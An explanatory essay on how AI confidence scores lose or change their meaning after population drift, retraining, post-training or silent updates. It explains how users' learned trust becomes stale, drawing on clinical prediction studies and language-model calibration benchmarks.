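# When an AI's confidence scores change meaning and users do not notice

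## What a confidence score means and what users learn from it

Many AI systems give each answer a confidence score, which estimates how likely the answer is to be right. People who use such a system for some time learn how much to trust its scores, and act accordingly. That knowledge can go out of date. The system may be used on patients or documents unlike the earlier ones, or its developer may replace the model, and answers with the same score are then right more or less often than before.

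Suppose a clinician reads chest X-rays with a diagnostic aid. Over a year, she has seen several hundred of its readings and heard how most of them turned out. When the aid reported 90% confidence, it was right about nine times in ten, so she now signs off the 90% readings quickly and spends her time on the rest. Then the supplier installs a new model. The screen looks the same, and nobody tells her about the change. Only six in ten of the new model's 90% readings are right, but she will keep signing them off quickly until she has heard about enough mistakes to notice the difference.

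The clinician is invented, but her situation is plausible. *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) examines a program that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. Its maker updates it every year, and manufacturers of such programs do not disclose what has changed in the algorithm or its training data. Users of this program at least know when a new version arrives. A change that the supplier does not tell users about is a *silent update*.

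### Scores and hit rates

A *confidence score* is the probability an AI system reports that its answer is right, given as a number or in words such as "probably". *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes two ways to get one from a language model. A developer can prompt the model to state its certainty, or compute a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. In the studies the paper reviews, computed scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than stated scores do. A developer who switches methods therefore changes how well the scores distinguish right from wrong answers, even though the answers stay the same.

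An aid is *calibrated* when its confidence scores match its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it scores at 80% are right. It is *overconfident* when its scores are higher than its accuracy and *underconfident* when they are lower. The table shows how many answers per hundred are right at each score for three imaginary aids.

| Confidence score | Calibrated aid | Overconfident aid | Underconfident aid |
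|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 45 | 75 |
| 70% | 70 | 55 | 83 |
| 80% | 80 | 65 | 90 |
| 90% | 90 | 75 | 97 |

Computer scientists often summarize such a table with one number, the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by score, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. If the bins are equally full, the overconfident aid above has an error of 15 points. The calculation ignores whether each gap is positive or negative, so the result doesn't show whether users should trust the scores more or less than they do.

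A user can do well with a badly calibrated aid if she knows how its scores are off. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives an extreme example, a respondent who puts 100% on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. This respondent is terribly calibrated because it is nearly certain of its wrong answers, yet anyone who has worked out the pattern can tell right from wrong every time. The user needs correct beliefs about how the aid's scores relate to its accuracy, and she can have these even when the scores are badly calibrated.

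### The learned mapping

Let f(c) be the share of answers with confidence score c that the system used to get right, and g(c) the share it now gets right. Let m(c) be the share the user believes to be right. The function m is her *learned mapping*, which summarises how she would bet if asked about each score in turn.

As a user sees outcomes, her mapping m moves closer to f. The mapping is *stale* when the system has changed, so that g differs from f, but m still follows f. Her error at score c is then m(c) − g(c). For the clinician, the error is 90 − 60, which is 30 points too much trust in each 90% reading.

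A newcomer who takes an overconfident aid's scores at face value makes the same kind of error, but his mapping is not stale, because it was never accurate. This difference affects how to read studies of first learning, whose participants start with a vague guess they have little reason to defend, while the clinician starts with a belief that several hundred cases have confirmed.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, write the mapping with two parameters:

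logit m(c) = b + w · logit(c)

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. The parameter b is *baseline trust*, and a higher b raises the believed accuracy at every score. The parameter w is *sensitivity to confidence*, or how much the believed accuracy changes when the score changes.

| b | w | Believed accuracy at a score of 50% | Believed accuracy at a score of 90% | What the user does with the scores |
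|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 90% | takes them at face value |
| −1 | 1 | 27% | 77% | discounts them all |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% | treats them as too extreme |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | ignores them |
| 0 | −1 | 50% | 10% | reads a high score as a sign of error |

In the experiment from which Li and Steyvers estimated these parameters, participants began with an average b of about 0.6 and w of about 0.7, rather than the values in the top row, so they took a reported 50% to mean roughly 65%.

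Medical statisticians describe the model's side in nearly the same terms. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, recommend a calibration intercept and a calibration slope. The intercept is 0 for a good model and negative for one that overestimates risk. The slope is 1 for a good model and below 1 for one whose estimates are too extreme. They give the example of a model for predicting blocked coronary arteries, built on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its intercept was −1.04 and its slope was 0.63. A doctor who had learned to take the model's estimates at face value where they were sound would have needed to change both her b and her w when she moved to Innsbruck.

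Two parameters cannot fit every curve, such as that of a user who trusts any score above 90% and disregards the rest. Van Calster and colleagues similarly warn that a model's estimates can still be wrong at some levels of risk even when its intercept is near 0 and its slope is near 1.

### How the meaning of a score changes

The simplest change is in *reliability*, the share of an aid's answers that are right, whatever their confidence scores. Reliability can fall without making a user's mapping from scores to accuracy out of date. Suppose a calibrated aid gives half its answers a score of 90% and the other half 70%, so its reliability is 80%. On harder cases it gives only a fifth of its answers 90% and the rest 70%, and its reliability drops to 74%. Each score still corresponds to the same accuracy, so the user has nothing to relearn.

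*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer version of a program that rates mammograms from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer, using 117,709 screening examinations from Norway. Accuracy improved with the newer version. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen examination with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, rose from 0.908 to 0.928. But the top score of 10 kept nearly the same meaning. Radiologists had found cancer at screening in 5.4% of the examinations scored 10 by the old version and 5.5% of those scored 10 by the new one, so a radiologist who had learned how often a 10 meant cancer could have relied on that knowledge after the update. The share for a score of 9 changed proportionally more, falling from 0.34% to 0.24%.

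Scores can also change while accuracy stays nearly the same. Fehr and colleagues ran three successive versions of the tuberculosis program on X-rays of 9,912 people in rural South Africa. The AUC was 0.78 for version 5, 0.79 for version 6 and 0.80 for version 7, but the median score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 28, 35 and 11. A screening programme that sent people with scores above 40 for a sputum test would have missed 20% of the confirmed cases with version 5, 11% with version 6 and 33% with version 7. Among the 4,976 people with a sputum result, about 3.7% of those who scored above 40 on version 5 had tuberculosis, compared with 2.6% on version 6 and 8.1% on version 7.

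*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) found the same with a rival product on 2,708 X-rays from Viet Nam. The median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 between versions. With the old cut-off, the share of people without tuberculosis whom the program correctly cleared fell from 45.8% to 23.1%, and the number of people to test rose by 36%. A new cut-off removed nearly all of the loss, which is good evidence that the scale had moved and that the program had not become worse at telling who had tuberculosis.

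Neither comparison observed anyone using the new version. Both teams scored stored images, so the figures show how much worse a programme would do if it kept its old cut-off, but not how many programmes kept it. The scores also rate abnormality, not the probability of being right. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of such programs, calls them "product-specific rather than standardized probabilities". I do not think this weakens the parallel much, since a user has to learn what a 40 means just as she has to learn what a 90% means.

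The most damaging change is a loss of separation, where right answers no longer get higher scores than wrong ones. Psychologists call the ability to tell the two apart metacognitive sensitivity, and Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, stress that it is distinct from calibration. An aid that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated but has no separation. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) measured a loss of this kind in image classifiers tested on unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three of four datasets, while average confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all four. On the same three datasets, the probability that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one fell by 0.15 to 0.18, where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy, calibration and separation all got worse together, and changes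 outside the laboratory may well combine in the same way.

The distinction affects what a user can relearn. If the scale has moved, she can adjust her baseline trust and be as well off as before. If the scores have lost their separation, the best she can do is pay them less attention by lowering w towards zero, and she can't recover the information they used to give her.

### Stale trust and stale distrust

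If the system becomes less accurate at a given score and the user doesn't notice, the user trusts that score too much, and m(c) is greater than g(c). This is *stale trust*, the clinician's problem. If the system becomes more accurate, or someone repairs a fault, m(c) is less than g(c), and the user has *stale distrust*. A supplier can cause stale distrust by trying to improve the system. For example, if users have learned to read an overconfident aid's 90% as 75%, and an update makes 90% mean 90%, they will keep subtracting 15 points when they no longer need to.

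In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) found that users remained distrustful after a system's confidence scores became sound again. Participants bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated question-answering system was right. One group saw ten answers with sound scores, then five wrong answers with high scores, then 45 more with sound scores. Their bets averaged 5 cents, against 7 cents in a group that never saw the faulty scores. Their distrust was understandable, because nobody had told them that the fault was over and five such errors gave them some reason to expect another.

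Outside such a game, outdated distrust may also be harder to correct. A clinician who accepts a wrong reading from the aid may hear about it when the patient returns, but if she overrules a correct reading or stops looking at the aid, she may never find out that it was right.

### When a stale mapping costs anything

A false belief about the AI does harm only if it changes what the user does. In the simplest case, she either follows the AI's answer or keeps her own, and a right answer is worth the same either way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers derive the best policy for this case, which is to follow the AI at every confidence score where it is more accurate than she is and keep her own answer otherwise.

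Suppose she is right 70% of the time on her own and follows advice scored 90%, which used to be right 90% of the time. If that advice is now right 80% of the time, following it is still best. She gets fewer cases right than before, but a perfectly informed user would do no better. If the advice is now right only 60% of the time, she would do better on her own, and by following it she loses 10 points of accuracy on those cases. She also loses accuracy if she keeps ignoring advice that has improved. If advice that used to be right 60% of the time is now right 85% of the time, ignoring it lowers her accuracy on those cases by 15 points. Her decision goes wrong only when her own accuracy lies between f(c) and g(c).

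The scores that do harm may therefore differ from those with the largest errors. Suppose the old aid was calibrated and an update makes it overconfident by one unit on the logit scale, so that logit g(c) = −1 + logit(c). Answers scored 90% are now right 77% of the time, and a user who is right 70% of the time should still follow them. Answers scored 80% are now right just under 60% of the time, so she should rely on her own judgment instead. Her cut-off for following the aid should rise from 70% to about 86%, and if she keeps the old cut-off, all of her losses come from scores in between. The same update does no harm in most of that range to a user who does no better than guessing, because the aid is still more likely to be right. The update affects the most decisions for users whose skill is close to the aid's.

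The arithmetic assumes that the user is equally accurate whatever the score. Often she will not be, since an X-ray that is hard for the program may also be hard for her. The arithmetic also counts all mistakes alike, although for a tuberculosis programme a missed case is worse than a wasted sputum test. And a clinician usually has more than two options. Suppose she asks a colleague for a second reading whenever she thinks the aid has less than an 85% chance of being right. The fall from 90% to 80% did no harm when she could only follow or refuse the aid, but now it leads her to skip second readings she would have wanted.

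## Measurements of models on new populations and after updates

What a user has learned about how often a model is right at each confidence score becomes outdated when those accuracies change. Researchers can measure this change without studying users. They run one model on two groups of cases, or two versions of a model on the same cases, and compare how often answers with the same score are right. The difference is how far off a user would be if she had learned the old accuracies perfectly and had not noticed the change. These studies do not measure how many users are in that position.

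Most of the clinical studies concern risk models, which give the probability of an event such as death or infection. A risk model overpredicts when its probabilities are higher than the share of patients who go on to have the event.

### When the condition becomes rarer or more common

Suppose a hospital builds a diagnostic model on patients of whom 10% have the disease, and a screening programme then uses the model on people of whom 2% have it. The disease produces the same findings in both places. The scores change their meaning all the same, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

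odds of disease given the findings = odds of disease beforehand × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the findings in someone with the disease divided by their probability in someone without it.

A score of 80% has odds of 4. In the hospital the odds beforehand were 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11, so the findings behind that score must have a likelihood ratio of 36. The ratio stays at 36 in the screening programme, because the findings are as typical of the disease there as in the hospital. But the odds beforehand are now 0.02/0.98, and multiplying by 36 gives odds of about 0.73. The probability of disease is therefore 42%, although the screen still shows 80%.

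The move divides the odds behind every score by about 5.4.

| Score for "disease" | Share with the disease where 10% have it | Share with the disease where 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 16% |
| 80% | 80% | 42% |
| 90% | 90% | 62% |
| 95% | 95% | 78% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

On the logit scale, the move subtracts about 1.7 from every score. A user who knew about it could correct for it by lowering her baseline trust b by that amount, without changing her sensitivity w.

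Answers of "no disease", by contrast, are now right more often than their stated confidence. At 80% confidence, the chance of disease used to be 20% and is now about 4%, so the answer is right about 96% of the time. The aid has become overconfident in its positive answers and underconfident in its negative ones. Most answers in a screening programme are negative, so a user who applies a single mapping from confidence to accuracy to both kinds may well conclude that the aid has improved.

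Differences of this size are common. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* attributes its model's miscalibration to a difference in how often patients had the predicted condition. The model predicts coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, a blood vessel inflammation that mostly affects young children, and the aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou. By the formula above, that difference alone changes the odds behind every score by a factor of 4.4. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which the tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and 10% at the other centres. If nothing else differed, a score of 80% that was accurate at the cancer centres would mean about 56% at the others.

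Populations usually differ in other ways too. Screening, for example, finds disease earlier, when its signs are fainter, so the likelihood ratio for a given score differs from the one the model learned.

### When the mix of cases changes

A single confidence score can cover very different cases. Suppose that two thirds of the X-rays an AI aid scores at 80% are sharp and it is right on 90% of those, while one third are blurred and it is right on 60%. Overall it is right on 80%, so the score is calibrated. At a clinic with older equipment, where two thirds of the X-rays with that score are blurred, the aid is right on only 70%, even though its accuracy on sharp images and on blurred ones hasn't changed. Scores keep their meaning when the mix of cases changes only if they were calibrated for each kind of case separately, and an ordinary calibration check doesn't establish that.

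A model can distinguish cases by features that nobody would think to check. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays that reached an AUC of 0.78. When the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on factors such as the make of scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to chance. The model seems to have relied heavily on how the hospital had handled the patient. In a hospital with one scanner and one kind of order, its scores would probably do little to separate patients with fractures from those without.

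A language model's user changes the mix of cases by asking about something new. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested five open models on seven sets of questions. On the sets with free-form answers, they asked each model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the confidence score. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had a calibration error of 7 points on school mathematics and 26 points on trivia, while Gemma 3 4B had errors of 12 and 41 points. When the trivia questions came with a passage to read, the errors fell to 16 points for Qwen and 24 for Gemma. A user who learned how far to trust Gemma's scores on mathematics would know little about how far to trust them on trivia.

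The confidence a model states in words or numbers also depends on the task. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B got 16% right on a hard exam with ten options per question, slightly better than the 10% expected from guessing. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 78 percentage points, compared with 50 for a score computed from its probabilities. If its stated confidence was always higher than its accuracy, that confidence averaged about 94%.

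### When the same findings come to mean something else

Outcomes can also change for cases that look the same. Van Calster and colleagues describe an analysis of EuroSCORE, a formula that surgeons use to estimate the risk of dying after heart surgery, covering 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the formula predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The predictions rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Mortality fell, presumably because surgery and the care around it had improved, so patients with the same risk factors were less likely to die than before. The AUC, which measures how well the formula ranked patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

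A successful model can cause this kind of change. If it identifies high-risk patients and doctors then treat them effectively, fewer of them have the predicted event, and the model's old probabilities become too high. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment, which makes this drift hard to tell from an ordinary error.

In extreme cases the ranking can also reverse. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* trained models to predict which callers would hang up before anyone answered. Between the first phase and the last, the centre's staff gained experience and managers changed the rota. On calls from the last phase, models built on basic data from the first had an AUC of 0.32 to 0.38, so callers with higher scores were less likely to hang up than callers with lower ones. In Li and Steyvers's terms, a user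 would have needed a negative w. Models trained after the changes reached 0.72 to 0.77 on the same calls.

Most drift in hospital models is milder. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive-care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, separates *level drift*, in which all risks move up or down together, from *structural drift*, in which the weights of individual risk factors change. Between the earlier and later years, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between a factor and death differed significantly, which looks like structural drift. But when the researchers tested a model from the earlier period on later patients, its calibration slope stayed near 1 and only the intercept moved, because the changes in the separate factors partly cancelled out. A doctor who used that model would have had to relearn her baseline trust in its scores and little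 else. However, the model overpredicted risk for the fifth of patients with the highest scores, and those are the patients whose scores a doctor is most likely to act on.

### How large the measured changes are

The best-known laboratory measurements are in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They trained image classifiers on the standard collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test images, covering 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five strengths. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's calibration error was above 12.7 points in half of the distorted versions and above 28.8 points in a quarter of them. On ImageNet, the figures were 10.2 and 16.4. Averaging ten separately trained networks reduced the CIFAR-10 figures to 3.7 and 11.0. Correcting the scores on undistorted images helped with mild damage but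 much less with severe damage, so a supplier's assurance that its product is calibrated can be relied on only for cases like those it checked.

Ovadia and colleagues also trained text classifiers on ten newsgroup topics and tested them on messages from ten others. A good classifier should become much less confident on an unfamiliar topic, but only the averaged networks did so consistently. In a test on DNA sequences, the researchers mixed ten familiar classes of bacteria with 60 unfamiliar ones. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the answers to which it gave a confidence of 90% or more. That figure depends on how many unfamiliar sequences the researchers included, since a classifier with only ten classes cannot be right about a bacterium outside them. The result therefore shows that classifiers can give high confidence to sequences they cannot classify correctly, but it is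 little evidence of how often a laboratory would encounter such sequences.

These 2019 experiments used artificial damage, while hospital records show slower changes. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on each of the nine following years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients but increasingly overestimated their risk. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. By the formula for a condition that becomes rarer, that fall alone would mean that a predicted risk of 20% corresponded to an actual risk of about 17%. A doctor would hardly notice such a shift, and she would have many chances to adjust to it over nine years.

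Among the seven models, overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) and a neural network. In her thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) traced these patterns to different causes. The overprediction common to all the models coincided with the falling event rate. The kidney models diverged from one another when the links between risk factors and injury changed. In models of death within 30 days, changes in the mix of patients disturbed the ordinary regressions more than the random forest and the neural network.

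The type of model may not tell a hospital how much drift to expect, because later results conflict with earlier ones. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 in later years, while random forests and boosted trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93.

Recent clinical studies contain much larger changes than the veterans' hospitals did:

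| What the model predicts | New cases | Ranking of patients | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid cancer that resists radioactive iodine | another hospital | AUC near 0.90 | slope 0.30; 61 events for every 100 predicted |
| Severe thirst after an operation | 152 later patients | AUC 0.88 | slope 0.58, intercept −1.23 |
| Infections that resist all antibiotics | patients of 2024 | not compared here | error rose from 6 to 35 points |

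The thyroid figures come from *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*. A slope of 0.30 means that the predicted risks differ much more between patients than the actual risks do, although the patients are still ranked in nearly the right order. The infection model, from *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections*, had only 210 training cases, and part of its decline is probably the usual drop in performance when a model built on so little data is applied to new data.

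The thirst model's drift would have been the hardest to predict. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, neither the frequency of severe thirst nor any of the model's six inputs differed significantly between the earlier and later patients, but calibration got much worse. A sample of 152 is too small to rule out modest differences, but a ward comparing the two groups would have found no reason for concern.

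*Validation is not enough* reports that in several deployed clinical systems, calibration worsened earlier than the AUC and by more. The decline was more closely associated with missing inputs and data delays than with changes in the patients' demographics or in how common the outcome was. These associations come from a handful of systems. If they hold elsewhere, a user's understanding of the scores may become outdated even when she sees the same kinds of patients, because the data reaching the model has changed.

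### How an update changes the scores

Replacing a model can change all of this at once, and a developer can do it in several ways without changing the interface.

Retraining on newer data is the most obvious kind of update that changes a model's confidence scores. The model's decision boundaries shift slightly, and the scores on either side of them change. A supplier who recalibrates a drifting model also changes its scores. *Dynamic Oculomics for Diagnostic Monitoring*, a review of eye-scanning models, treats recalibration as a new version that requires "an explicit bridge to earlier outputs".

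For language models, the best-studied change is *post-training*, the further training that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Xie and colleagues explain why it can produce overconfidence. A model first learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text. Suppose that in 70% of the relevant passages the answer to some question is A, and in the rest it is B. If p is the probability that the model gives to A, the training loss is

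−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = 0.7, so the training rewards the model for matching the frequencies. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, adjusts the model to collect as much reward as possible. If A earns a reward of 1 in 70% of cases and B in 30%, the expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which keeps growing until p = 1. Practical algorithms limit how far each step can move the model, but every step goes in the same direction. Methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers have a similar effect, since their loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens.

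*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a developer who trains for high benchmark scores will end up with a model that guesses.

Changing the prompt can change a model's confidence scores without any retraining. A chatbot's developer usually places instructions before the user's question, and the user never sees them. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) asked older and newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models to judge whether summaries were faithful to their sources, and varied the instructions for stating confidence. The revised instructions lowered the calibration error and spread the scores more widely on every model. An edit to hidden instructions can therefore improve calibration and still make a mapping learned from the earlier scores wrong.

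Compression makes a model cheaper to run, either by storing its internal numbers less precisely or by training a smaller model to imitate it. The most probable answer often stays the same while the probability assigned to it changes. Routing sends questions to different models, usually to save money on easy ones. Suppose a large model is right on 90% of the answers it scores at 90%, and a small model is right on only 60% of the answers it gives that score. If a third of the answers scored at 90% start to come from the small model, only 80% of them will be right overall. The user cannot see which model produced an answer, and so cannot tell whether its score corresponds to 90% accuracy or 60%.

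### Scores before and after post-training

OpenAI published an early comparison in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers on a subset of a multiple-choice test closely matched how often the answers were right. After post-training they matched much less well, and the calibration error rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, and that dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. On a question with two options, that correction turns a reported 90% into 71% and a reported 99% into 86%. A user of the uncorrected scores for whom a w of 1 had worked before that training would now need a w of 0.4. The correction does not change the ranking of answers on such a question, so in this case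 post-training had made the scores more extreme without removing the information in them.

Later training can also restore calibration. Xie and colleagues took Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further on correct examples. Its average calibration error fell from 16.3 to 3.4 points, and the probability that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 0.81 to 0.88. More reinforcement learning, or training on preferences, made the scores less dependable. The extra training covered the same seven kinds of task as the tests, so the improvement is close to the best that could be expected. After the training on correct examples, a user who had learned to distrust the old scores would have trusted the new ones too little.

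Reinforcement learning does not have to inflate confidence either. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) trained models with a reward based on their own confidence and improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy. Xie and colleagues' argument therefore applies to the usual rewards, which depend only on whether an answer is correct or popular.

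Post-training can change how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as the scale of the scores. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematical problems in different ways. They measured confidence as how sharply the model's probabilities favoured a few continuations, both before it began to reason and after it had finished. Given one problem the model would solve and one it would fail, the starting model's early confidence was higher on the first 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. After reinforcement learning this fell to 32%, so early confidence tended to be higher on problems the model would fail. Confidence measured after the reasoning was still useful for this model, and a vote among the tenth of its solutions with the highest confidence raised its accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%.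 For a version trained to copy a larger model's solutions, the same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%.

Users do not normally see these internal signals. But if a developer displayed one as a confidence score and then changed the training method, the score's meaning would shift and in some cases reverse.

### Scores across released versions

Users of a commercial chatbot experience the combined effect of all these changes, usually without being told what changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers had dropped from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task over the same period. GPT-4's accuracy dropped partly because the model had become less responsive to prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The study did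 not record confidence scores, so it is evidence that reliability changed while the product name stayed the same, but it is only suggestive about calibration.

Three years later, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated confidence directly. It put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. The questions were divided equally among four types: moving objects, calculations, particular words in well-known books, and facts that no model could have known, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Some successive versions compare as follows.

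| Older → newer version | Accuracy | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 → 4.5 | 67% → 75% | 12.4 → 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 75% → 76% | 14.1 → 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | 58% → 71% | 16.9 → 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 71% → 69% | 11.0 → 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% → 83% | 19.8 → 8.6 |

Calibration error usually fell from one version to the next. Opus 4.5 was the exception, with better accuracy than its predecessor but slightly worse calibration. Even when calibration improves, users have to relearn what the scores mean, and it changed a lot between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

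In the same data, three settings of GPT-5 that differ only in how much reasoning they allow had calibration errors of 6.7 to 7.8 points, and the smaller GPT-5 Mini and Nano had errors of 9.1 and 8.3. Routing requests among these would change a service's average calibration little. Routing between Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the Pro model of the same generation could change it much more, because their errors were 34.4 and 8.6 points. Flash-Lite's scores clustered near 25% or above 80% and had little relation to whether the answer was right.

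The test has only 200 questions, all written by one person, and half of them test recall of odd facts or outright guessing. The figures rank the models on this test and would be different on a user's own work. Newer models have also replaced most of these models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests more recent ones from six laboratories on questions that require searching for evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% were right. With that many answers, chance could shift the accuracy by about seven points either way, which would explain less than half of the gap. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the standard condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Across all six laboratories, 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence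 of 80% or more.

Switching a product from one of these two models to the other would therefore change what "98%" means by about 15 points. The switch might also remove most of the variation in the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly everything in the top range, so its users could learn to discount every score by the same amount but could not use the scores to decide which answers to check. This fault is often worse in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

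### Overconfidence, underconfidence and what averages hide

Most of the changes measured so far shift high scores towards overconfidence. Answers scored at 90% are right less often than before when a disease becomes rarer, treatment improves, images are damaged or a model is trained for reward. They are right more often when a model moves to a place where the disease is more common, or when a supplier corrects an overconfident model.

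Models can also be underconfident without users being told. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty* tested a model for cancer patients on later patients at the same centre, and the model mainly underestimated risk for those with low to moderate scores. Claude Opus 4.6, the best calibrated model in *ConfidenceBench* by the study's main measure, was underconfident on all four types of question. A user who had learned to discount the confidence scores of earlier chatbots would make this error worse by doing the same with Claude Opus 4.6.

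It is hard to predict whether a model will overstate or understate risk in a new place. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of death from COVID-19 that researchers tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, there were 65 deaths for every 100 predicted. The plausible range for a new group was 23 to 189, so the model might overstate the danger fourfold or understate it by nearly half. The calibration slope was more predictable, with a range of 0.34 to 0.66. A slope below 1 means that the model exaggerates the differences in risk between patients, and this would happen wherever a hospital used it, even if the average prediction was right. *Perioperative risk scores* illustrates this pattern with an example in which the average prediction looks fine, but patients with a predicted risk near 100% have the event 75% of the time and those with a predicted risk near 0%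 have it 25% of the time.

The expected calibration error avoids this problem because it measures the gap between score and accuracy at each score before averaging. But it is a poor guide to how much a user has to relearn. Suppose that accuracy at some score is 10 points above the score in the old version and 10 points below it in the new one. The calibration error is 10 points in both versions, but a user who still expects the old accuracy is off by 20 points.

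If two versions of a model give each confidence score in the same proportion of answers, the average gap between their accuracies at each score lies between the difference of their calibration errors and the sum. For Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose errors were 12.4 and 14.1 points, the gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 26 points. So if a supplier publishes only the average errors, and they are nearly equal, users cannot tell whether a mapping from scores to accuracy made for the older version is still almost as good or has become useless.

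Weighting by number of answers can also hide a large drop in accuracy within a small group. Suppose a model gives a score of 90% or more to only 50 of every 1,000 answers, and users accept those answers without checking. If accuracy in that group falls from 90% to 60%, the calibration error of a previously well-calibrated model rises by just 1.5 points. In *ConfidenceBench*, the error of several models varied by more than that between repeated runs on the same questions, so a developer who watched the average would take the change for noise.

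The same thing happened with EuroSCORE in real patients. At the end of the study, it predicted an average mortality of 7.6%, while actual mortality was 2.8%. That is a gap of only 4.8 percentage points, but the predicted odds of death were nearly three times the actual odds. If the odds were off by the same factor for every patient, someone with a predicted risk of 30% had a real risk of about 13%, and a surgeon might refuse to operate because of that difference.

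Errors can even cancel out among answers with the same score. In the screening programme, where the disease had become five times rarer, positive answers scored 80% were right 42% of the time, and negative answers with that score were right 96% of the time. If about three in ten of the answers scored 80% are positive, the overall accuracy at that score is still about 80%. The calibration curve therefore looks correct there, even though more than half of the people whom the aid reports as having the disease with 80% confidence don't have it.

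## Theory of how many outcomes it takes to detect a change
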